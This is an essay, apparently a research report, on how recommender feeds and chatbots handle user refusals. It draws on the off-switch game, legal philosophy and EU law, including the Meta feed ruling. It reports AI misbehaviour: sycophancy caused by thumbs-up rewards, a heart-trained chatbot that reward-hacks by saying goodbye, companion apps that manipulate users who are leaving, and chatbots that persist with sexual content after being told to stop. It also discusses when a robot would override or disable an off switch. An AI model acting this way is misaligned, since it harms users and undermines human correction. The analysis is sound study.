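Suppose a system describes videos only by whether they contain football. A viewer values match highlights at 2 points and betting videos, which also contain football, at −3. Whatever else would have played is worth 0. The viewer accepts 80 highlights and refuses 20 betting videos. The system treats all 100 videos as similar, with an acceptance rate of 80%, and with β = 1 the best-fitting value for football is about 1.4 points. The 20 refusals then look like occasional slips, but the viewer loses 3 points each time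 the system overrides one.

Irrelevant features do much less harm than missing ones. They make the robot more obedient than it would be with the right features, but it still does better than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a way for the robot to detect that it is missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders whatever they are, and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had received no others. A robot with the right features can nearly always find some preferences that make a single order sensible. If the robot often can't, it goes back to obeying. In simulations, this improved results when features were missing and didn't worsen them in the long run when none were. The test would miss the problem in the football example, though, because each refusal looks sensible by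 itself, as a dislike of football.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. This position still treats a refusal as evidence. The system should follow the refusal because it may have misunderstood the person, and that reason gets weaker as the system improves.

### The refusal as an off switch

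*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot trying to help someone would let that person switch it off. The robot has a plan but isn't sure whether the plan is good for the person. It can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide.

In a feed, the plan might be to show a week of betting videos, with the refusal button as the off switch. Suppose the system thinks there is a 75% chance that the videos are worth 4 points to the viewer and a 25% chance that they cost the viewer 6. Showing them regardless has an expected value of

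0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 6 = 1.5.

If the viewer always decides correctly, the videos appear only when they are good for the viewer, and the expected value is 0.75 × 4 = 3. The system should let the viewer decide, even though it predicts they will probably like the videos. The table shows what happens if the viewer sometimes decides wrongly, or if the system is more confident. For simplicity, mistakes in either direction are equally likely.

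| System's confidence that the videos are good for the viewer | Show them regardless | Viewer decides, never wrong | Viewer decides, wrong 20% of the time | Viewer decides, wrong 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

A system that is 75% confident should follow the refusals of a viewer who is wrong 20% of the time, but override those of a viewer who is wrong 40% of the time. At 95% confidence, it should override both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has reliable information about what it should do, which the toddler lacks, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

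An overconfident system can override a refusal it should have followed. Suppose the system is 95% confident when the evidence supports only 75%, and the viewer is wrong 20% of the time. It will show the videos despite the refusal, and the viewer will get 1.5 points on average instead of 2.1. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version in which the robot learns from what the person communicates. It proves that when the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. But a system made as uncertain as possible would be of little use.

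In the game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe, the robot can learn about the person's preferences only by letting them use the switch. They acknowledge that if it had other sources of information, the robot might do better to disable the switch, collect the information and then decide. A recommender has another source, watch time, and collects more of it by continuing to show the videos.

Both models also assume that the robot has no interests of its own. But a platform usually earns more when people watch more, so its estimate of how much they enjoy what they refused is not neutral. Even on the evidence view, this is a good reason to restrict when a platform may override refusals. The instruction view gives a further reason, which would apply even to a platform with perfect motives and predictions.

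### Reasons that a refusal excludes

People ordinarily decide what to do by weighing the reasons for and against it. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that there are also exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons.

One of his examples is arbitration. Two people who can't settle a dispute agree to accept an arbitrator's decision. The loser may still think the arbitrator got it wrong, but can't use that as grounds for ignoring the decision. If each of them could weigh the decision alongside their original arguments, going to an arbitrator would have been pointless.

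If a refusal works in the same way, it gives TikTok a reason not to show betting videos and another not to act on the prediction that the viewer would enjoy them. A hard filter works this way, but a large penalty in a ranking formula doesn't. Raz's idea is only about what someone acts on, so TikTok could still estimate how much the viewer would like betting videos, as long as the estimate didn't affect whether it showed them.

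An exclusionary reason can exclude some considerations and leave others in place. If someone has refused all news, their likely interest in a story is no longer a reason to show it to them, but the refusal probably doesn't exclude a danger to their life, so they might still get a flood warning for their street.

Not everyone accepts that such reasons exist. The legal philosopher Donald Regan thought an authority's directives were better understood as indications of what people already had reason to do, which is close to the evidence view. This is plausible for an arbitrator who is wiser than the parties, but less so for refusals, because people don't normally have to show good judgment before others must take their "no" seriously.

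Raz's own theory of legitimate authority doesn't fully support the instruction view either. He held that a directive normally binds people if they would act better by following it than by relying on their own judgment. By that standard, TikTok would have to obey the viewer only while the viewer was the better judge of what to show. The instruction view needs another explanation of why a refusal binds, and many philosophers find one in how consent works.

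### Refusing as a normative power

A normative power is an ability to change what people may or must do by communicating an intention to change it. Promising and consenting are examples. If you tell a friend they may borrow your car, they can take it without wronging you, although nothing about the car or the journey has changed. If you say no, they may not take it, even if they correctly predict that you wouldn't miss it.

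Predictions are still useful when someone hasn't given an answer. A friend who needs to get to a hospital and can't reach you might reasonably take your car because they know you would agree. They can't use that reasoning after you have refused, because your answer replaces their guess. Most recommendations rely on similar guesses. People don't approve each video in advance, but when they open TikTok they give it general permission to choose, and engagement is a sensible basis for choosing. Pressing "Not interested" withdraws part of that permission.

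On this account, a refusal counts only if the person meant to refuse and roughly understood what they were doing. An accidental press doesn't count. Facebook's superhiders hid posts to mark them as read, so their hides don't count either. A participant in Li and colleagues' study pressed "Not interested" to get more niche posts, which is a different request from the one on the label.

Even under the instruction view, then, a platform has to work out whether users meant to refuse and how much they refused. If a viewer refuses twenty betting videos, that is good evidence that they meant to refuse the topic. It matters much less that they watched the videos to the end, because people can refuse things they enjoy.

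A platform might object that the feed is its own product. A newspaper reader can't order the editor to drop the racing page, and someone who dislikes TikTok's choices can leave. One reply is that the feed takes up the viewer's time and attention, to which the viewer has a stronger claim than TikTok does. The objection still has some force, since the viewer chose to open the app.

The other reply is that the platform offered the button. A company that tells users that pressing it will stop recommendations from a channel has in effect promised to stop them. This reply works even if the feed belongs entirely to the company, but it binds the company only to what it said. TikTok never offered to remove a topic through its Manage Topics setting, so a viewer who still sees some betting videos after using it can't say TikTok broke a promise. A platform could avoid most such duties by promising very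 little, unless the law requires more.

### Sugden's case for opportunity

The economist Robert Sugden, a critic of the idea of an inner rational agent, gives a different argument for leaving the decision to the user. In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004) and *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that economists should ask what a person has the opportunity to get instead of which outcome is best for them.

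Sugden thinks economists usually write as if they were advising a benevolent planner who will decide what is good for everyone. He would rather address people directly and show them arrangements that each could accept. People who don't know what they will want next week still have reason to want the opportunity to get it. A cafeteria customer who takes cake on Monday and fruit on Tuesday may have no consistent preference between them, but a cafeteria that sells both has served the customer well on both days.

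Bernheim's method can leave betting and cooking unranked, but Sugden doesn't need a ranking. He would ask whether viewers can have a feed with or without betting, whichever they want at the time. A working refusal control that they can easily reverse gives them that choice. If TikTok overrides the refusal because it predicts that the viewer will enjoy the videos, it takes away an opportunity even if the prediction is right.

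The approach helps less when the viewer hasn't asked for anything. TikTok still has to choose a first video, and the viewer's freedom to change the feed later doesn't determine which one it should be. Opportunities also take effort to use, and a viewer who has to find a setting four menus down to remove betting doesn't have much of one, as the surveys of YouTube users suggest.

### Authority over one's own feed

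A user has authority only over what the platform sends them. The betting viewer can tell TikTok to stop recommending a tipster to them, but can't forbid TikTok to recommend the tipster to people who like his videos.

A refusal can be an instruction for the user's own feed and evidence for other people's. On X, a refusal also affects what people with similar behavior see. Those people haven't refused anything, so it is only a clue to what they might dislike, and X is right to weigh it against their own engagement. Reports are different because the platform has to check whether the post breaks a rule.

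The question is harder to answer for shared feeds. If a family shares one YouTube account on the television, a parent who presses "Don't recommend channel" also removes the channel from the children's recommendations. Nobody in the family has sole authority over that feed. YouTube can't tell who is holding the remote, so the best solution may be separate profiles.

### Can a refusal bind the person who made it?

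People also disagree with their own earlier decisions. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about a woman who asks her obstetrician not to give her an anesthetic during labor, even if she begs for it. When she begs, the doctor has two sincere instructions from the same patient. If a refusal binds because of who made it, her second instruction seems to have the same authority as her first.

Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) examines this kind of self-binding. Homer's Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens' song without steering toward them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tie him tighter if he asks to be released. Elster distinguishes this from simply resolving to resist, because self-binding sets up something in the outside world that makes it harder to give in later. Setting a keyword filter to block betting videos from a feed would be self-binding, unlike firmly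 intending to swipe past them.

But Ulysses also told his crew to ignore his later orders. Someone who presses "Not interested" has asked TikTok for less betting content, but hasn't asked it to ignore them if they change their mind. The natural reading of an ordinary refusal is that the person can withdraw it at any time without explaining why.

People who want a refusal they can't reverse need a control that is clearly labelled as binding. Britain's GAMSTOP scheme lets people exclude themselves from licensed gambling websites for six months, one year or five years, and they can't cancel during that time. The commitment is clear when they sign up, so a company that later turns them away doesn't have to guess which of their wishes is the real one. A platform that made every press of "Not interested" irrevocable for six months would impose a commitment most users hadn't asked for.

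Sugden would prefer that a refusal be easy to withdraw. He describes a responsible person as someone who treats their past, present and future choices as equally their own, and he doubts that many people want to restrict their later selves. The *Digital Addiction* experiment suggests that many people do want this, at least briefly, since most participants who could limit their app use kept doing so. But they could raise a limit for the following day, so this is evidence of demand for short commitments, not six-month ones.

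### Does watching again withdraw the refusal?

The betting viewer may never go back to a settings page. They may just stop pressing the button and watch what appears, as some of Kaplan and colleagues' accounts did before the refused videos returned. TikTok should update its estimate from this watching if the refusal is evidence, but if the refusal is an instruction, TikTok has to determine whether the viewer has withdrawn it.

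People who engage with content they've refused usually haven't withdrawn the refusal. Withdrawing a refusal is itself a normative power, so the person has to mean to do it and communicate that. Li and colleagues' participants often watched without thinking about the algorithm. Someone who told a colleague to stop bringing them cigarettes, then smoked one the colleague left on the desk, hasn't asked for more.

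If watching a refused video counted as withdrawing the refusal, the platform would also benefit from failing to follow the refusal. People can watch a refused video in their feed only if the platform shows it to them. A platform could then get around any refusal of betting videos by continuing to show them until the viewer watched one.

A search is a better sign of a change of mind because the viewer starts it, but it may still be narrow. Someone who searches for the odds on one cup final has asked for those results and may not want betting videos in their feed afterwards. The platform could ask whether the refusal should still apply, and the viewer could withdraw it with one press. But a platform that asks every evening will eventually get a yes from someone who is tired of the question. European law already deals with several of these problems.

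### Objections in data protection law

Article 21 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers people's objections to an organization's use of their personal data, and it treats those objections in two different ways.

If the organization relies on the public interest or its own "legitimate interests" to justify using the data, a person can object on grounds relating to their particular situation. The organization must then stop, unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests, rights and freedoms, or needs the data for legal claims.

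For direct marketing, however, a person can object at any time, without giving grounds, and the organization may no longer use their data for that purpose. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's guidance, *The right to object to processing of personal data*, it must stop as soon as it receives the objection. The objection is therefore very close to an exclusionary reason. A betting company, for example, can't keep sending someone personalized offers after they object, even if they used to click on every one.

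The other kind of objection also involves weighing, but it doesn't quite fit the evidence view. An organization that overrides such an objection is claiming that something else matters more, not that the person secretly wants their data used. A refusal could therefore be a real instruction and still be overridden by a strong enough competing interest, such as the flood warning. This balancing gives a platform no reason to treat the viewer's own watch time as a competing interest.

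Article 21 concerns the use of personal data, so it doesn't directly govern what a platform must do when someone clicks "Not interested". The platform can keep using that person's data to recommend videos but leave out the ones they refused. It needs some data to do that, because it has to keep a record of the refusal.

### The Meta ruling

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with feeds more directly. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, such as a chronological feed. If a platform offers several options, Article 27 requires it to let users choose and change their option directly and easily. Article 25, as reproduced in Prighter's *Online interface design and organisation*, prohibits designs that manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions.

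In 2025, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court because Facebook and Instagram didn't save a user's choice of a feed without profiling. Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*, explains that both services went back to the profiled feed when the user closed the app or moved between sections.

The Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta on October 2, 2025. It found that making people repeatedly choose a feed without profiling wore them down and infringed their autonomy, so the design was a prohibited "dark pattern". Because choosing that feed takes an active step, the court found it implausible that moving around the app "constitutes a deliberate choice to undo that selection" (quoted in Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*).

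According to CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*, the choice must last until the user changes it. The court also ordered Meta to make the option easier to reach on several screens, including Facebook's home page and the Reels video sections of both services. It set a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million, for failing to comply. It rejected some of Bits of Freedom's other requests, including one for a "Profiled" label on screens.

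Meta appealed, but before the hearing it withdrew its challenge to the finding that it had broken the DSA. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) therefore dealt mainly with whether the case was urgent and how large the penalty should be. On March 10, 2026, the court upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta still disputes the finding and told the court it would contest that finding in full proceedings, since the original ruling was only preliminary.

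Meta made the changes in the Netherlands on January 6, 2026, though about 4% of users were not due to see them until mid-March. It has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. In August, Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported that Meta seemed to be complying with all the orders, after months of testing made harder by different versions of the apps.

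The order applies only to Dutch users and concerns the choice of a whole ranking system, not the refusal of a topic or a channel. No court in this case has yet had to decide whether watching a refused video withdraws the refusal. Still, the reasoning fits the betting viewer well. If someone must make a choice deliberately, ordinary use of the app is poor evidence that they meant to undo it. Watching a recommended video is more active than changing tabs, but it is still ordinary use. Fabbri also reports that the European Commission's preliminary findings against Meta in July 2026 said highly personalized recommendations can put users into "autopilot mode". If so, their viewing is even weaker evidence that they have reconsidered.

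### How often may a company ask again?

The DSA addresses repeated requests, but less firmly. Article 25 lets the Commission issue guidelines on practices such as repeatedly asking people to make a choice they have already made, but doesn't list this among its prohibitions. The article also doesn't apply to practices that the GDPR or EU law on unfair commercial practices already covers, which limits its use against repeated requests for consent to data use.

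The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, announced on October 21 that it had agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus, a proposed reform of the EU's digital laws (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that, under this position, a website would have to wait at least four months after a user refuses cookies, the small files that websites use to recognize visitors, before asking again.

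The website must wait four months before asking again, but the refusal lasts until the visitor says yes, and ignoring the question doesn't count as a yes. A platform that treated betting videos the same way could ask after four months whether the viewer wanted them back, but would keep them out of the feed if the viewer didn't answer.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a stronger measure that would require websites to follow refusals people set once in their browser, instead of asking them on every site. The Council removed this requirement in June 2026. Rijo's *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied out* (2026) reports that a coalition wants it restored, with binding signals that apply separately to each organization and purpose. A person could then refuse advertising cookies from everyone except one newspaper.

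None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has to adopt its own position before it can negotiate with the Council. Cornelißen (2026) expects that to happen in February 2027, citing the German news site netzpolitik.org in *Daten-Omnibus*.

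## What do chatbots do with refusals when they learn from user feedback?

Suppose the betting viewer also talks about football with a chatbot that keeps suggesting bets. The viewer types, "Stop suggesting bets. I'm trying to quit." The viewer has now said what they are refusing and why, which a press of "Not interested" would not show.

The chatbot can follow the refusal for the rest of the conversation, because the model's input for each reply includes the earlier messages. The company can also store the refusal for later conversations. Or it can use the conversation to train its next model, where the refusal becomes a tiny piece of evidence about what users in general like. Training changes the model for everyone, so it is a poor way to follow one person's instruction.

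### From a thumbs-down to a new model

Developers improve chatbots partly through reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes answers to a prompt, developers score them using several reward signals, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Some of these signals can come from users, including thumbs up and down, emoji reactions, whether people keep chatting or return the next day, and corrections they type when an answer is wrong.

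A thumbs-down is a weak form of refusal because it rejects one answer without showing whether the problem was the facts, the tone or the subject.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It still considers this signal useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But in its early assessment, the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

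An invented example shows how this can happen. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs score is multiplied by a weight of 0.2 and added to the main score, the honest answer wins by 0.86 to 0.78. At a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 1.05 to 0.95, even though the main scores are the same.

Thumbs ratings are explicit feedback too, so the preference for explicit signals over implicit ones isn't enough to justify putting refusals first. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer just after reading it, and people can like flattery that serves them badly. Someone who types "stop" is making a request rather than rating an answer.

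OpenAI's tests didn't catch the sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company launched it, although some expert testers had found the model slightly off. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Neither account separates the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

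### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta measured the effect of one such signal on its own. People who use the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts and used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to versions of the chatbot trained with different weights on the heart reward.

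| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

About 0.1% of replies get a heart, so the 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The trained versions were more cheerful, and the biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Safety scores also fell slightly.

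People often leave a heart when they are signing off, so messages with "bye" in them were twice as likely to get one. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye in one reply after another to people who weren't leaving. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

The team's choice of signal also affects what the model can learn from a refusal. The team compared hearts, thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs by how well each predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, and the same rise in thumbs-downs with 7% lower odds. The team chose hearts partly for this reason, which means it used an engagement signal, return visits, to help decide which explicit feedback would count.

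In the training data, replies that received a heart were labeled 1 and all others 0. A reply that made someone type "stop" therefore got the same label as one that someone enjoyed without giving it a heart. The helpfulness and safety rewards could still penalize the reply that prompted "stop", but they were based on expert annotators' judgments, not the user's objection.

### Learning from what people type next

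A typed correction carries much more information than a heart reaction. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) took just over a hundred conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS, and labeled every user message after the first for praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, correcting it, and asking for something the answer had left out. From the fifth message on, 109 of 111 messages contained feedback, and little of it was praise.

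Software has trouble recognizing this feedback. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Praise could also be misleading, because some people in LMSYS praised a model to encourage it to keep producing harmful material.

The researchers then tested whether objections could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had objected to, either using the objection or working from the original request alone, and trained two small models on the results. Including the objection improved scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but lowered them in all four on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests.

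Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. Part of the problem is that someone who asks for a shorter answer may want only that answer to be shorter, but training can turn the request into a general tendency that affects people who never asked for it.

### What a sentence can refuse

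A typed refusal can also be conditional. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 12 of 22 participants wanted to set rules for a chatbot after learning about its conversational strategies, such as "stop digging so deep on days I'm tired". To follow that rule, the chatbot would have to work out which days the user is tired.

A user's reason for refusing also helps show how long the refusal lasts and what it covers. "I'm trying to quit" suggests that bets will still be unwelcome tomorrow, and that the refusal covers an offer of free bets but not advice on closing a betting account. "I'm about to watch the match" would suggest that the user only wants a pause.

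People refuse things in a chat by sending messages, which is also how they show interest. TikTok can record watching and pressing "Not interested" separately because they are different actions. If a chatbot company measures engagement by counting messages, then "no", "I said no" and "why do you keep doing this?" will all count as engagement.

### When the user says goodbye

A goodbye is a refusal that applies only to the present conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends or romantic partners, respond to goodbyes. Across three sets of chatbot conversations, people said goodbye in 11.5% to 23% of conversations, and more often in longer ones.

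The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges, they sent a stock goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. Two of the researchers sorted the replies into six kinds of emotional manipulation, and they analyzed only the replies both agreed on.

On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a well-being app called Flourish, produced none. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which some people might see as ordinary politeness. Another 13% used language of physical restraint. Because GPT-4o wrote the user's side, these percentages describe how the apps respond after a short, typical chat, not how often real users receive such replies.

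Two experiments then measured the effect on people. In one, 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In the other, 1,137 adults read a short exchange with an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines their results.

| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterward | Messages sent afterward | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
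|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer, but not because they enjoyed it. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger led people to send more messages after all five replies. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, about 75% of people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. Others pushed back, including one who replied "weirdo..." when the chatbot described grabbing their arm.

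A system that rewards replies when the user keeps talking would count such an answer as a success. Han and colleagues list continued conversation among the signals a developer could use. By that measure, a reply that describes grabbing the user's arm would score about seven times as high as a polite goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues didn't establish whether the apps' replies came from this kind of training, developers' instructions or something nobody intended.

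Measuring people's longer-term attitudes would catch some of these tactics. Restraint and neediness made people much more inclined to stop using the app and to criticize it to others. Hinting at one more thing to say kept people longest but had no significant effect on either, although people recognized it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. A developer who checked only whether users planned to stay would have no reason to remove it. People were judging an imaginary app, and might behave differently with a companion they had talked to for months.

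### When the chatbot carries on

Users of Replika, a companion app, have reported that their refusals had no effect. For *AI-induced sexual harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 Google Play Store reviews of the app from September 2017 to October 2023. They filtered these by length and kept the negative ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 1,040 of those as complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot, and the researchers confirmed 800.

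In 177 of the 800 reviews, users described persistent sexual behavior by the chatbot, often after they had objected. One had said no several times. In 85, users described safety measures that didn't work. Some had downvoted the messages or told the chatbot to stop. Others had chosen a relationship setting such as "friend" or "brother", in one case to prevent flirting, and the chatbot flirted anyway. Another 93 reviews complained that romantic or sexual messages led to an offer of a paid subscription.

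These numbers don't show how common the problem was. People with a complaint are more likely to write a review, and the researchers selected for complaints. They had no chat logs to check the reviews against, and 317 reviews were too vague to show the context. The reviews are also several years old. Replika restricted its sexual features in early 2023, after Italy's data protection agency took action against it, and such complaints then fell sharply.

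Namvarpour and colleagues suggest one reason why feedback might fail to protect people. They cite research that Replika's main users are young men, who are more likely than others to start offensive conversations with chatbots. A model trained on that group's feedback may suit other people badly, since one person's downvotes could be outweighed by many other people's upvotes. A user's choice of the "brother" setting shouldn't be weighed against other people's votes at all, because it concerns only that user.

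Chat logs provide better evidence of what companions write. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 of them shared parts of their conversations. The companions coaxed people to keep talking and pushed unwanted sexual content on them. One companion threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their companions online, so the study shows that these behaviors occur, but not how often.

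Some safety tests now treat continuing after a refusal as a failure in itself. *CompanionSafe* (2026) instructs its classifier to flag sexual behavior that persists after the user expresses discomfort, refuses or asks the companion to stop. This rule makes no exception for users who kept replying. *AICompanionBench* (2026) has a similar category.

### How long does "stop" last?

A chatbot may follow an instruction at first and lose track of it later. In one test from *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 received an instruction in the ninth turn of a conversation never to recommend a product that cost more than $50. Eight turns later, it recommended headphones for $349. Five of the seven models in the study broke numerical rules in this way.

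*StateWise* (2026) found that models follow instructions less and less as a conversation gets longer. They also keep following instructions the user has withdrawn, at a rate of about 9% to 13% on each turn after the change. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) found that a small model also followed withdrawn requirements in programming tasks, and the problem got much worse as the number of requirements grew. Keeping a separate list of the requirements still in force eliminated it in those tests.

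Both mistakes matter when a refusal should last until the user withdraws it. The viewer who is trying to quit needs the chatbot to remember the request after an hour of talking about football, and someone who refused spoilers until they had seen a film needs it to stop withholding them afterward.

Training is a poor way to make a model follow one person's refusal, but it can make the model better at following whatever refusals people give it. *StateWise* used automatic checks to identify replies that followed the current instructions, and trained models to prefer them over replies that followed withdrawn ones. This reduced the second mistake by 8 to 22 percentage points, to below the original model's rate.

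Most of these tests used rules that a program can check, such as a ban on commas or digits. It is harder to judge whether a chatbot has brought up a user's divorce. Models may also be better or worse at avoiding a subject than at avoiding commas.

### Forgetting something and not mentioning it

The simplest way for an assistant to remember a user across conversations is to add everything it has stored about them to the text the model reads with each new question. *PersistBench* (2026) says many products do this. A refusal can be stored this way too, as a note that the user doesn't want to discuss a subject. The model then reads about that subject at the start of every conversation and has to avoid mentioning it.

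"Don't mention this" and "forget this" are different requests, because the first may require the assistant to keep the information. Someone whose mother has died may not want the assistant to mention her, but would want it to remember her death so that it doesn't suggest a Mother's Day present. Someone who typed their home address by mistake would want it deleted.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested the second kind. They wrote 50 long artificial dialogues containing 135 requests to forget something. Each dialogue had a copy in which small talk replaced the requests, so a system that had never stored a fact got no credit for forgetting it. They tested six memory systems, plus two models that read the whole dialogue and had no separate memory.

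No setup passed on more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%). The standard was strict, since a system had to withhold the fact from direct questions and five kinds of trick, keep unrelated memories and, in most cases, still be able to learn similar facts. But results were poor even on direct questions, where the best setup succeeded 54% of the time and 13 of the 19 were below 20%.

Many of the memory systems had no way to delete a memory when the user asked, and some stored the request like any other message. Others deleted too much, including one that erased the user's street address without being asked. Requests to forget a whole subject, such as everything medical, were among the hardest to carry out, and they are the closest equivalent to refusing a topic on TikTok. Xie and colleagues always asked about the facts that were meant to be forgotten, so they didn't measure how often an assistant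 raises a refused subject on its own.

*Reglos* (2026) describes an experimental memory system that handles requests to forget by rule. It marks every such request and keeps a list of what it is supposed to forget. When a user sets a new task, the system finds the most relevant past exchange. If that exchange contains a request to forget or comes just before one, the model gets no memories at all.

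Deleting messages by hand can also leave traces. In an example in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), a user of Google's Gemini removed the messages that mentioned Paris, but the rest of the conversation still indirectly revealed the information.

OpenAI currently treats a request to stop mentioning something separately from a request to delete it. According to its help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can select "Don't mention this again" beside some remembered information, or tell ChatGPT not to use it. Either option reduces future references but leaves the source in place. To remove a saved memory completely, users have to delete it, the chat where it first came up, and any other chats, files or connected apps that contain it. Even if they turn memory off, OpenAI may use some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

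Someone who selects "Don't mention this again" would reasonably expect ChatGPT never to mention the subject again, but OpenAI commits only to reducing mentions of it. OpenAI also doesn't explain on the help page whether the request still applies after the user brings the subject up again.

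## Which rules could decide when a refusal wins?

A complete rule for refusals would specify what people see after they refuse something, after they keep watching it anyway, and after they change their mind.

To compare five such rules, imagine that TikTok gives the betting viewer a clearer button, "Stop recommending sports betting", and the viewer presses it once. They may still watch betting videos that they search for, that friends send or that the system lets through. Months later, they may want betting videos back in their feed.

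| Rule | After one refusal | If the viewer keeps watching | If the viewer changes their mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier negative weight | Fewer betting videos, perhaps none | They return once predicted engagement outweighs the penalty | They return if the viewer watches enough of them or cancels the refusal |
| Hard filter | None that the system recognizes | Still none | They return when the viewer cancels the refusal |
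| Rate limit | Unwanted videos stay below a set average share | The limit stays, but betting videos can use it up | The viewer raises the limit or stops flagging betting |
| Fading refusal | Few or none at first | They return sooner | They return eventually, whether or not the viewer has changed their mind |
| Question when signals conflict | None that the system recognizes | TikTok asks, and shows none without a yes | They return after a yes |

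### A heavier negative weight

The simplest rule subtracts a penalty from the score of anything that resembles what the viewer refused:

score = predicted engagement − w × match with the refusal.

The match runs from 0 to 1, and w sets how much the refusal counts. If a betting video has a predicted engagement of 0.9, a match of 1 and a w of 0.5, its score is 0.4, and a cooking video with a score of 0.6 ranks above it. If the viewer keeps watching betting videos and the predicted engagement rises to 1.2, the betting video's score becomes 0.7 and it ranks first again. Unlike X's penalty, this one doesn't shrink when the viewer stops pressing, but predicted engagement can still rise enough to outweigh it.

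In *CTRL-Rec*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) add typed requests to a film recommender's score in much this way. They had a language model judge how well films suited 220,000 simulated requests, then trained a faster model to imitate those judgments. In a study with 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, people felt more in control and more satisfied than with traditional controls, and engagement didn't fall. The researchers hope to support requests such as "Never recommend me war movies". But that request would have only a finite weight in the sum, so a war film with a high enough engagement score could still appear. They mention filtering by a threshold as an alternative.

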